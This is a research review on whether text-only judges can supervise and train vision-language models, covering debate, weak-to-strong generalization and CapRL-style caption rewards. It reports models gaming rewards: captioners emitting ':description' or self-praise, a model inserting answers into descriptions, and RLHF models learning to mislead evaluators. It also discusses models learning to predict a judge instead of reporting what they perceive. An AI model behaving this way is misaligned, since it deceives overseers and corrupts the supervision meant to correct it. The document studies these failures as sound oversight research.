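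- The judge also receives the two descriptions, but no arguments. This would measure the value of a second witness.
- A judge no better at reasoning than the debaters reads the same transcripts. If the gains disappeared, they probably came from the larger model's reasoning.

Differences between benchmarks hint that the judge mostly contributed reasoning. Adhikari and Lapata say that the judge added significant value on MMMU, which they regard as a reasoning task and on which all four models were weak. The clearest failure they name came from MME, where many questions simply ask what is in the picture. Two observations are not enough to confirm this explanation, especially since the benchmarks also differ in format and difficulty.

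A sample verdict in the paper shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The question was whether a picture contained fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. The first debater counted two gray cars and one minivan, and concluded that two was less than one. The second said that one of the two "gray cars" was a tandem bicycle and the other was the minivan. The judge noticed that the first debater's description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky, so it sided with the second debater and answered no. Comparing each debater's claims with its own description was a sensible way to judge reliability. But a judge could have answered no by arithmetic alone, without deciding which debater was right about the picture, because two is not less than one and one is not less than one.

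The judge did not follow its instructions closely either. It gave the second debater's premises a middling mark for acceptability, then wrote that they had received top marks on everything. The scoring scheme may still have made the judge more careful, but the judge did not derive its verdicts mechanically from the scores.

A sample debate between the two Molmo models shows that a dispute about perception can leave the judge unable to choose. The image was a map of the United States, with darker states having more hospital beds per million people. In the first round, one debater said that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and the other said that New Jersey was darker. In the second round, they swapped positions. A judge reading the transcript can conclude that neither debater is reliable, but it cannot tell which state is darker. One debater also argued that New Jersey's dense population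 made a high number of beds likely, but this is a guess from general knowledge that the judge could have made without the debate.

### Errors and lies that the experiment leaves out

The judge never sees a question on which the two models agree, so it cannot correct an error that they share. On MME, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision are right on 82.9% and 74.6% of the questions and disagree on 625 of them, or 26.3%. By the same reasoning as before, both must be wrong on 8.1% of all questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.171 × 0.254 = 4.3%.

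The two Molmo models, which come from the same developer, are both wrong on 14.5% of the MME questions. They agree on 72.3%, so about one in five of their agreed answers is wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, and the calculation assumes that every model always answered yes or no. Still, even a perfect judge of debates between the Molmo models could not score above 85.5%.

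Adhikari and Lapata found that more accurate models disagree less, so the judge will have fewer errors to correct as models improve. Whether shared errors become rarer at the same pace depends on why the models make them.

The experiment also does not test deliberate lying. Unlike Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, Adhikari and Lapata did not assign debaters wrong answers to defend. They present this as an advantage because it avoids role-play and works when a question has more than two possible answers. But their results therefore cannot be used to rebut the imitation argument, which concerns a debater that describes an image it knows is absent.

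The debaters also may not always have believed the answers they argued for. The prompt tells the model to find premises that support "the answer assigned to you". A model that looks again and reaches a different answer has no way to concede. In the hospital example, the first debater kept its answer but reversed the observation that was supposed to support it, which looks more like advocacy than reporting what it saw.

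### Checking a criticism or trusting it

A study of code and grid puzzles by Elasky and colleagues offers a way to predict when debate should help a text-only judge. Debate helped when the judge tried to verify criticisms instead of weighing them as testimony. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did some checking of their own in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts, compared with 31% and 53% in the other two.

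All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, which researchers often give as the reason debate should work. But in the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was hardly better at checking than the unaided judge, so it could offer little help.

If the image contains the answer, a critic that can see it will normally know more than a judge that cannot. But the judge can only check objections to the other debater's reasoning, not objections about what the image shows. Debate with a text-only judge should therefore work best when the debaters agree on what they see and disagree on what follows from it. Adhikari and Lapata did not separate the debaters' disagreements about what the image shows from those about what follows from it. Somebody with access to the images could test the prediction by doing this with the existing transcripts.

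Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left the judge's score essentially unchanged in the successful pairings, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues saw little effect from changing the number of turns. Adhikari and Lapata always ran two rounds, so their results don't show whether the second one helped. In the hospital example, the second round erased whatever information the first had contained.

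In two of the three successful pairings, the judge improved mainly by rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more harmful error when verdicts serve as rewards, because it teaches the model that flawed work is good enough. The same concern applies to training on a text-only judge's verdicts.

Their results depend on the details of the set-up. One of the gains shrank when they gave the judge a simpler prompt, because part of the original gap came from unusually poor results under consultancy, but it remained significant. Adhikari and Lapata give their judge a long, elaborate prompt, and a different one might also change the gap between their two protocols.

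### Pointing at the image

Debaters could give a text-only judge more information by saying exactly where in the image their evidence is. Irving and colleagues built a prototype of this in 2018, with people as both the debaters and the judge. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw a blank canvas. The debaters could talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the canvas, and each could reveal only one pixel of the photograph per game.

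"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters argue over whether an image shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot deny that the spot is green, since revealing one pixel would prove it, and so claims that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot. Each new lie commits the liar to more claims about specific parts of the image, until the two disagree about a single pixel and the honest debater reveals it.

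The debaters rarely need to use their pixel. If one makes a false claim about a colour, the other can immediately expose it, and a debater who doesn't has in effect accepted the claim. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, but they based this on informal games and left a proper experiment to later work.

The rectangles would help the judge much less if no pixel could be revealed. The liar could say that the centre of the rectangle was brown, and the judge would have only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on. The two Molmo models in the study by Adhikari and Lapata are in roughly this position. They can point to places in an image, which Adhikari and Lapata count as a form of evidence for the judge. A text-only judge cannot look at those places, but it can check the pointers for contradictions, for instance if a model claims to see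 four cars and points to three. The study does not measure whether pointing made any difference, and the two Molmo models were the least accurate of the four on the disagreement sets.

Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial visual access in future work. Some newer systems already mix models that can process images with models that can't. *WISE* (2026) assigns debate roles based on what each model can process. "Solvers" receive the image and propose answers, while "reflectors" may or may not receive it. *WISE* aims to improve the group's answers rather than to supervise the models, and a gain in the group's accuracy would not by itself show what the models without the image contributed.

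A text-only judge could also receive a revealed pixel as text. A simple program that neither debater controls could report the colour at any position a debater names, much as the quotation tool reports whether a passage appears in a story. On the motel sign, the debater that answered MMOTEL could name a point on the stroke of the second M, where its opponent would have to predict either the background or part of an O. One white pixel would not prove that the letter is an M, but several well-chosen ones might rule out the O. The method would work less well for questions such as whether a person in a photograph looks worried, which no small set of pixels can settle.

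## Can a text-only judge's verdicts train a model that sees?

A developer can train a model on a judge's verdicts in the hope that it will answer questions about new images better without a judge. The text-only judge in the debates run by Adhikari and Lapata was right only about 59% of the time, so a model that copied its verdicts exactly would learn many wrong answers. But models trained on flawed labels do not always copy the errors.

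### How a student can surpass its supervisor

Burns and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They measured success by how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student closed:

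performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that correctly named the object in 56.6% of test photographs. A student model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 41.5% ((64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6)) of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached with correct labels.

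The explanation has two parts. First, the student may already represent the right concept, so the labels only have to bring it out. AlexNet's student had learned from unlabelled images, and probably grouped them by the kind of object they showed before it saw any labels. Second, the supervisor's errors must be hard to imitate. If the student can't find a pattern in them, it learns the pattern in the correct labels instead.

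Burns and colleagues tested the second part by changing the kind of errors in the labels. Students became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were correct labels flipped at random, but a student that could reproduce its supervisor's predictions exactly hardly improved on the supervisor. When they added the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could just repeat it, the share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

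Results also varied by task. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to predicting a judge's verdicts. An extra training term that rewarded confidence in the student's own predictions raised recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference between supervisor and student was largest, but no method worked well in every setting.

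When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, longer training often raised the student's accuracy at first and then lowered it as the student learned the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long, and that the supervisor must generalize well.

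### Supervisors that can see

Later studies repeated the experiment with images, but their supervisors could see the images too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, used small image classifiers to supervise larger ones. In one test, a classifier with 72.40% accuracy labelled small photographs in 100 categories. A larger classifier trained only on its predictions reached 78.48%, compared with 79.90% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 81% of the gap. (In many of their other tests the student also received the correct labels, so those results do not show what weak supervision can do alone.)

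Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, supervised CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The supervisor was again an image classifier that labelled the same pictures. When adapted in two common ways, CLIP learned the supervisor's errors so closely that it was only about as accurate as the supervisor. Li and colleagues instead learned one typical representation for each category, starting from CLIP's representation of the category's name. This improved on strong baselines by 3.67%. Unlike a text-only judge, their supervisor could see the pictures but could not read.

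### Why a text-only judge's errors are easier to learn

An image classifier may fail because an object is small or badly lit. A stronger model may find these errors hard to predict, because it does not necessarily fail on the same pictures. A text-only judge cannot see the picture, so when the debate does not settle the question, it tends to favour the answer that sounds more likely. The student can often tell which answer that is, because it reads the same question and has also learned from large amounts of text.

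For example, suppose two judges each label 1,000 signs, of which 100 are misspelled. The first judge makes random errors on 10% of normal signs and 10% of misspelled ones, where it gives the usual spelling. The second always gives the usual spelling. Both are right on 900 signs, but they teach different rules:

| Rule the student could learn | Matches the first judge's labels | Matches the second judge's labels |
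|---|---|---|
| Report the printed letters | 90% | 90% |
| Give the usual spelling | 82% | 100% |

Overall, the first judge's labels reward reading the sign, even though a tenth of them are wrong. The second judge's labels reward ignoring the letters, so a student that could read MMOTEL before training might learn to answer MOTEL, and further training on those labels would strengthen the habit.

A real judge falls somewhere between the two. Its verdicts also depend on what the debaters write, which makes its errors less regular. A researcher could test how learnable those errors are by checking how often the student repeats the judge's wrong answers. Burns and colleagues measured this for their students, but Adhikari and Lapata do not report it for theirs.

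### Training on debate verdicts

Adhikari and Lapata turned their judge's verdicts into training data in four steps:

1. The judge chose an answer in each debate and explained its choice.
2. A text-only model, the same one that served as judge, rewrote this as an explanation of the answer, using the debaters' descriptions of the image. The prompt told it to write as if it could see the image, and not to mention the debate.
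3. The student received the image and the question, and learned to produce the explanation.
4. They tested the student on a benchmark that they had left out of its training.

They did the same with verdicts from consultancy. One student was LLaVA-1.5, a relatively weak vision-language model that had taken no part in the debates. The other was LLaVA-OneVision, one of the four debaters. The results, in percent correct, were:

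| Student and training | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no extra training | 33.5 | 69.1 | 33.7 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, consultancy | 33.3 | 59.3 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, debate | 36.6 | 75.4 | 44.4 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, no extra training | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, consultancy | 47.7 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, debate | 51.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 67.5 |

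Debate training helped both students on all three benchmarks. (The paper's text gives LLaVA-OneVision's gain on MMMU as 6.3 points, but its table shows 4.7.) The training questions came from other benchmarks, so the students must have learned something more general than the judge's answers, such as a way of reasoning or of presenting an answer.

Consultancy produced twice as many explanations as debate, but they were less useful, and LLaVA-1.5 lost almost 10 points on MME after training on them. The judge accepted more wrong answers in consultancy. When it accepted conflicting answers from both models to the same question, the student would learn to give both answers about one image.

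### The judge or the stronger debater?

The students might have improved simply by learning from better models. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 scored below all four debaters on every benchmark. Its training explanations drew on what those debaters reported seeing, so for this student the experiment looks much like ordinary training of a weaker model on the output of stronger ones.

Qwen2.5-VL was the only more accurate debater that LLaVA-OneVision could have copied. After debate training, LLaVA-OneVision scored slightly below Qwen2.5-VL on MME (82.1% against 82.9%) and MathVista (69.4% against 70.3%), as one might expect if it had learned mainly from that model. But it scored 51.1% on MMMU, well above Qwen2.5-VL's 46.8%, so copying a stronger debater's answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

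However, the explanations came from the same large reasoning model that served as judge. A student could have learned better reasoning from them even if the judge had chosen the winning answers badly. This would probably help most on MMMU, which has college-level questions.

A fairly simple control would show whether the judge's verdicts mattered. The same text-only model would write explanations for the same questions, in the same format, but always in support of the answer from Qwen2.5-VL, the best debater. The verdicts would have added to what students could learn from Qwen2.5-VL only if students trained on the judge's choices improved more than students trained on these explanations.

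Two more versions would complete the comparison. One would use explanations for a randomly chosen debater's answer, to show how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning style alone. The other would use explanations for the correct answer, to provide the ceiling needed to calculate the performance gap recovered. Adhikari and Lapata report none of these three controls, so their results show that the whole procedure works but not that it works because of the text-only judgment.

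### Learning to predict the judge

Higher accuracy also does not guarantee that the student's explanations match its image. In one sample explanation, a text-only model wrote that a blue umbrella in a boat "appears partially obscured by the black umbrella", a detail it had to get from the debaters. If a debater had misread the picture and the judge had accepted the mistake, the student would have learned to report something that was not there.

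In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu discuss the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its supervisor cannot check. A model rewarded for answers that the supervisor accepts might learn to report what it perceives, or it might learn to predict what the supervisor would say, a failure known as the "human simulator".

The two strategies give the same answers wherever the supervisor is right. On an ordinary motel sign, a model that reads the letters and a model that predicts the judge both answer MOTEL. They differ on the MMOTEL sign, where a judge that expects normal spelling penalises the model that reads the letters and rewards the one that predicts the judge. More verdicts from the same judge would not correct this. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and recover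 none of the gap.

The experiments by Burns and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded copying. But the supervisors were small models, and the students may have had little practice predicting such models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be much better at imitating people. A vision-language model with a text-only judge could already be similarly good at imitating its judge, because it has learned from text what a reader is likely to find plausible.

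### A reward model that never read the story

An experiment with text seemed to confirm that training can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people approve of, and another model learns to earn high rewards from it. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge either answers to questions about long stories or programs written to solve a given problem. After training, the models convinced the evaluators more often but were no better at the tasks. Some of the programs were partly wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators had written.

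In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story. The trained model received only the beginning of the story, which they estimate was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When they reran the original set-up, the model learned to answer with the same letter almost every time, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly.

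Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected by chance. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it no longer fell, so the missing story does not fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the two reward models used for the story task and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

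The original team replied in a version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long text, and they cited earlier debate experiments in which the judge also lacked the story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help. In the work by Khan and colleagues, for example, judges were given verified quotations and an opposing debater.

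The criticism weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF but makes it more relevant to text-only judges, because a reward model without the story is in much the same position as a judge without the image. The match is imperfect because the trained model also lacked most of the story, whereas a sighted model has all the evidence that its judge is missing. A closer test would give the full story to the trained model and withhold it from the reward model. Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both models or to neither, so their results do not show what would happen when only the reward model lacks it.

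### Letting the image decide

Another approach uses a model's text to decide what to check, then checks it against the image. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe images. To compute the reward, a separate vision-language model compares the new description with a reference description, looks for omissions and contradictions, and checks each one against the image. If the image contradicts the reference, the image takes priority. The reward combines scores for correctness, completeness and writing quality, with little weight on writing quality.

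Lu and colleagues call this weak-to-strong because the reference can be worse than the description it helps to improve. In the first round, the references came from the same 8-billion-parameter model before training, not from a smaller one. The student can earn a higher reward by stating more true facts than the reference does. If the reward measured similarity to the reference instead, the student would do best by copying it, including its mistakes.

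They support this with a simple probability model. Suppose an image contains N facts and the reference states m of them, chosen at random. If a description states c true facts, the probability that it covers everything in the reference is:

c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

If a street photograph has eight facts and the reference states two, the probability that a description includes both is 4/8 × 3/7 = 21% with four true facts, 54% with six and 100% with all eight. The probability keeps rising even after the description states more facts than the reference. A false claim is penalised if it concerns a fact that the reference also mentions. The probability of avoiding a penalty is 6/8 = 75% with one false claim and 6/8 × 5/7 = 54% with two.

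The assumption that the reference states random facts is doubtful, because two descriptions from the same model tend to mention the same conspicuous things and may make the same mistakes.

To see what each input contributed, Lu and colleagues repeated the first round of training without the image or without the reference. They scored the results on CapMAS and DecapBench, two benchmarks that use AI judges. Factuality and precision roughly measure correctness, and recall roughly measures completeness.

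| What the reward model received | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS average | DecapBench precision | DecapBench recall | DecapBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.25 | 77.91 | 82.73 | 55.61 | 69.17 |
| Both descriptions and the image | 81.48 | 81.52 | 87.80 | 58.83 | 73.32 |
| Both descriptions, no image | 81.37 | 81.04 | 86.87 | 56.45 | 71.66 |
| New description and the image, no reference | 76.27 | 77.65 | 85.80 | 53.24 | 69.52 |

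When the reward model judged from text alone, without the image, training still achieved about 87% of the full gain on CapMAS and 60% on DecapBench. Factuality hardly changed, and the largest loss was in recall. Removing the reference hurt performance much more. These results are better evidence than the debate experiment that a text-only judge can help train a model that sees, because the reference came from the student's own starting point and not from a stronger model. The student may still have learned something from the reward model about what good descriptions contain.

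Factuality probably improved, even though the judge had no access to the facts, because a model that invents a detail in one description often leaves it out or contradicts it in the next. A judge that penalises contradictions between descriptions therefore discourages such inventions, even if it sometimes penalises the wrong one. The reward model without the story had no second description to check against.

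The student must also have had the relevant information to begin with. Lu and colleagues froze the student's image encoder and trained only the part that produces language. Training therefore changed how the student used or reported the visual information, which fits the idea that weak supervision brings out existing abilities.

How a developer uses the reward also matters. Lu and colleagues had the untrained model write eight descriptions per image and then trained it to imitate the one with the highest reward. Its average scores fell slightly on both benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning with the same reward raised them. Another run kept the image but dropped the correctness score, so it rewarded only completeness. The descriptions covered more of the image, but CapMAS factuality ended at 76.03, slightly below where it started.

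In a second round, descriptions from the newly trained model replaced the original references, and the model trained again from its original starting point. Factuality on CapMAS rose to 86.42, while precision on DecapBench fell from 87.80 to 86.42. Lu and colleagues kept the image in this round, so it is unclear whether a text-only judge could keep improving a model this way.

The benchmarks average over many kinds of claim, so they could hide a text-only judge's failure to catch errors that the student makes every time. If the student always reads MMOTEL as MOTEL, a judge that has the photograph might still notice the extra M, but a text-only judge would count the matching descriptions in the student's favour.

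## How are image descriptions rewarded for their usefulness to a text-only reader?

A text-only model cannot check whether an image description is true, but it can try to use the description. Several research groups train a sighted model by rewarding it when a reader who has only its description answers questions about the image correctly.

The most developed version is CapRL, which Xing and colleagues released in September 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They saw problems with two common ways of training a model to write captions (descriptions of images). A model that imitates reference captions learns only one description per image, although many others would be equally good. A model that learns from a judge's overall scores can exploit the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or short captions.

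### How CapRL computes the reward

For each image, the training goes through five steps:

1. The captioner, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, receives the image and an instruction to describe it. It writes several different captions without knowing what the reader will be asked.
2. The reader, a text-only model of the same size, receives one caption and a multiple-choice question about the image. Its instructions are to answer strictly from the caption, and one of the options is that the caption does not contain the answer.
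3. The reader answers N questions, drawn at random from those available for the image. The same question can come up more than once. A program shuffles the options each time, because the reader tends to favour certain positions in the list.
4. The caption's reward is the share of these answers that match the answer key.
5. The training algorithm compares the rewards and makes the better captions more probable.

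In symbols, the reward for a caption c is:

R(c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

where each r is 1 if the reader's answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.

The last step uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes each caption's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the captions for the same image, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result is the caption's advantage. Training raises the probability of captions with a positive advantage and lowers that of captions with a negative one, while a penalty limits how far the captioner drifts from the original model. If all the captions for an image earn the same reward, the captioner learns nothing from that image.

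Suppose that there are four questions about the photograph of the misspelled motel sign: what the sign says, where it stands, what colour the car is, and how many windows the building behind it has. The reader answers each question once for each of four captions:

| Caption | Correct answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign stands beside the road. | 1 | 0.25 | −1.41 |
| A sign beside the road reads MMOTEL. There is a red car below it. | 3 | 0.75 | +1.41 |
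| A sign beside the road reads MOTEL. There is a red car below it. | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A sign stands beside the road. There is a red car below it. | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The captioner therefore becomes more likely to write the caption with the correct spelling and less likely to write the shortest one.

The caption that misreads the sign gets the same reward as the one that leaves out its wording, because a wrong answer and "cannot answer" both score 0. Guessing therefore can't lower the reward when the captioner is unsure how the sign is spelled, and this could encourage hallucination. The CaptionQA benchmark, by contrast, gives partial credit for "cannot answer".

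### What the training achieved

Xing and colleagues trained their captioner on about 75,000 images, including photographs, charts and documents. They then tested it with Prism, an evaluation in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from a captioner's descriptions. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Captioner | Prism average |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the starting model | 39.9 |
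| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.3 |
| 3B model trained with CapRL | 48.3 |
| 3B model trained on scores from UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| 3B model trained on scores from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |

CapRL raised the average by 8.4 percentage points, enough for the small model to match one 24 times its size. The gain was largest on questions about infographics (from 40.2 to 64.8) and smallest on a set of visual mathematics problems (from 22.6 to 23.4). Prism closely resembles the training reward and uses a fine-tuned version of the same reader, so the improvement is mainly evidence that the captioner learned what it was rewarded for.

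The last two rows of the table come from judges that could see the image and gave each caption an overall score. UnifiedReward gave short captions higher scores, and the captioner eventually wrote nothing but ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored long captions higher, and the captioner learned to add irrelevant passages, including repeated claims that its description was excellent. Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are fundamentally unreliable. However, both judges were small models without an answer key, while the text-only reader used a key written by a much larger model. A judge that saw the image and had the same questions and key might have done much better.

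Captions are also training material for new vision-language models, and this provides a more independent test because the new models answer the benchmark questions with the image available. Xing and colleagues used their trained captioner to describe 5 million images. They then compared models trained on these captions with models trained on two established caption datasets, ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks:

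| Captions used in the extra training stage | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| ShareGPT4V, 1 million | 56.7 | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| DenseFusion, 1 million | 57.1 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| CapRL, 1 million | 59.7 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CapRL, 5 million | 62.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 |

Some of this advantage could have come from better images, so they also wrote new captions for the images in the older datasets. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose from 56.7 to 58.7 on the ShareGPT4V images and from 57.1 to 59.9 on the DenseFusion images. Since the images were unchanged, the new captions themselves were better training material.

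The method also needs few questions per image. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three questions raised it to 48.5. One question is probably enough because the captioner writes its description without access to the question, so even a single question trains it to describe anything a reader might ask about.

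### Where sight enters

The reader can't see the image, but the supervision still depends on it. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B looked at each image and wrote five multiple-choice questions and their answer key. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered every question several times, both with the image and without it. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions that it usually got right with the image and wrong without it.

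A filter tests each question without the image and removes those that a reader could answer from its language prior. Those questions add noise because good and bad captions earn the same reward on them. When Xing and colleagues trained a captioner on 20,000 examples that the filter had rejected, it scored about 1.1 points lower than one trained on 20,000 examples that had passed. The gap might have been larger with a less strict filter, because some of the rejected questions were still hard to answer without the image.

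Testing the questions with the image makes the key more reliable, since two sighted models have to agree on an answer. But the models belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes. If both read MMOTEL as MOTEL, the wrong spelling can enter the key. In the example above, the caption with MOTEL would earn 0.75 and the caption with MMOTEL only 0.50, so the training would favour the misreading.

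The captioner started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model used to filter the questions. Because the filter removed most questions that this model could not answer from the image, the reward seldom depended on details that the captioner could not already make out when asked about them directly. This suggests that the captioner mainly learned to report more of what it could already see, and Xing and colleagues describe the training as unlocking the model's potential. Determining whether its perception also improved requires other tests.

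### Rewards without an answer key

Without an answer key, a developer would have nothing to compare the reader's answers with. The developer could still reward a caption for letting the reader answer at all, for making the reader confident, or for seeming relevant to the question. But these rewards measure how much a caption tells the reader, whether or not it is true. A reader told that the sign says MOTEL will be at least as confident about the spelling as one correctly told that it says MMOTEL.

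Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Visual Question Answering with Language Model Feedback*, used a method called LAMOC to train a captioner on 1,000 pairs of images and questions, without answers. They tried two rewards. One was the text-only reader's rating of how closely the caption related to the question, given as 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The other was the probability that the reader assigned to its own answer.

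With an 11-billion-parameter reader, the confidence reward raised the score on A-OKVQA, a benchmark that combines images with general knowledge, from 35.1 to 37.9. The relevance reward raised it to 37.6. With three smaller readers, the confidence reward added less than one point.

Du and colleagues also examined whether the two rewards were reliable. Of the four readers, only the largest gave higher relevance ratings to captions that led to better answers. Confidence was more reliable, since answers with a higher probability tended to be more accurate. These checks required a benchmark with known answers, so a developer who can train without an answer key still needs one to check whether the reward tracks accuracy.

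The reader might have been answering from its language prior rather than from the caption. Asked about the topping on some doughnuts, it might say "chocolate" whether or not the caption mentioned any. Du and colleagues read the captions behind 100 correct answers and found only 6 that were irrelevant to the question, which suggests that the reader did not often guess correctly without help. But a sample of correct answers cannot show how often a false caption led the reader to a confident wrong answer. The trained model's captions were sometimes ungrammatical or incomplete, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on good prose.

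The more recent *SafeCap* (2026) uses captions to make vision-language models safer. During training, a text-only model answers questions from the caption alone. A separate judge rates responses from 0 to 5 for how well they meet the legitimate needs behind the question. The scale measures relevance and detail, so a thorough answer based on a false caption could still receive a high rating.

### Models that read their own descriptions

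A model can also serve as its own text-only reader. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, first trained a vision-language model by rewarding correct final answers and the required output format. It learned to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. They then required the model to describe the image before it reasoned about the question, and added a reward for the description:

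total reward = answer reward + format reward + 0.1 × caption reward

The model's language component receives the description without the image and tries to answer the question. The caption reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The correct answers came from 11 existing datasets with about 273,000 questions in total, so no additional model had to look at the images to write them.

In a smaller test, Xia and colleagues added the two changes one at a time. They trained on questions about charts for the first two benchmarks below and on questions about everyday scenes for the other two:

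| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards only | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| Model also describes the image first | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| Description also earns a reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Writing a description first accounted for most of the improvement, and rewarding the description added about two points on each benchmark. Some of that gain may not be due to the reward, because the full method also relied on gradually relaxing the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a constant penalty, it scored at most 60.9 on MathVista.

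Unlike the captioner in CapRL, this model knows the question when it writes the description, so it could earn the caption reward by putting the answer in it. Xia and colleagues therefore told the reader to reply "Hacking Sample" to any description that contained reasoning or conclusions. When they set the drift penalty very low, the model still put a short chain of reasoning where the description belonged and left the reasoning section empty.

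*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) proposes much the same test. The model writes down all the visual information it needs, then tries to answer again from only this text and the question. If it gets the right answer, the method treats the text as "visually faithful" and rewards it. But this tests usefulness, so a false description can pass. And since the same model writes and reads the text, it may understand a vague description that another reader would find unclear.

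### From images to video

In June 2026, Xing and colleagues extended their method to video under the name CapRL++. Two larger vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini-3-Flash, wrote the questions and the answer key, partly so that the key would not depend on the biases of a single model. Some questions were about what was in the video and others about the timing of events, such as when a man first opens a blue door. The 4-billion-parameter captioner trained first on images and then on about 20,000 video questions, mostly about clips shorter than 30 seconds.

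Captions received a small additional reward for properly written timestamps in chronological order. A program can check the format and order from the text alone, but not whether the times are accurate. Only the questions about timing rewarded accuracy.

On the video version of Prism, the average rose from 41.2 to 47.5, slightly above Qwen3-VL-235B's 46.0, even though that model was one of those that had written the key. Scores on a benchmark on the timing of events roughly doubled, from 10.4 to 21.4. Xing and colleagues also used their model's captions to train other video models, and compared them with GPT-4o's captions for the same videos. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.9 for one model and from 43.9 to 50.2 for a larger one. Most of the gain came from three benchmarks on locating events in time. On Video-MME, a general test, the smaller model improved only from 68.7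 to 70.2. The new captions contained timestamps, so much of their advantage may come from this added information rather than from better descriptions overall.

The experiments with video also showed that the reward is noisy when the reader answers only one question per caption. Suppose one caption lets the reader answer correctly 70% of the time and another 60%. With one question each, the better caption scores higher in 28% of cases (0.7 × 0.4) and the worse one in 18% (0.3 × 0.6). Xing and colleagues found that drawing four questions instead of one raised the average on three video benchmarks from 43.9 to 46.0, and on five image benchmarks from 47.3 to 48.4. Drawing eight brought no further improvement. They attribute the noise to the reader's preference for certain answer positions, which averages out only over several shuffles.

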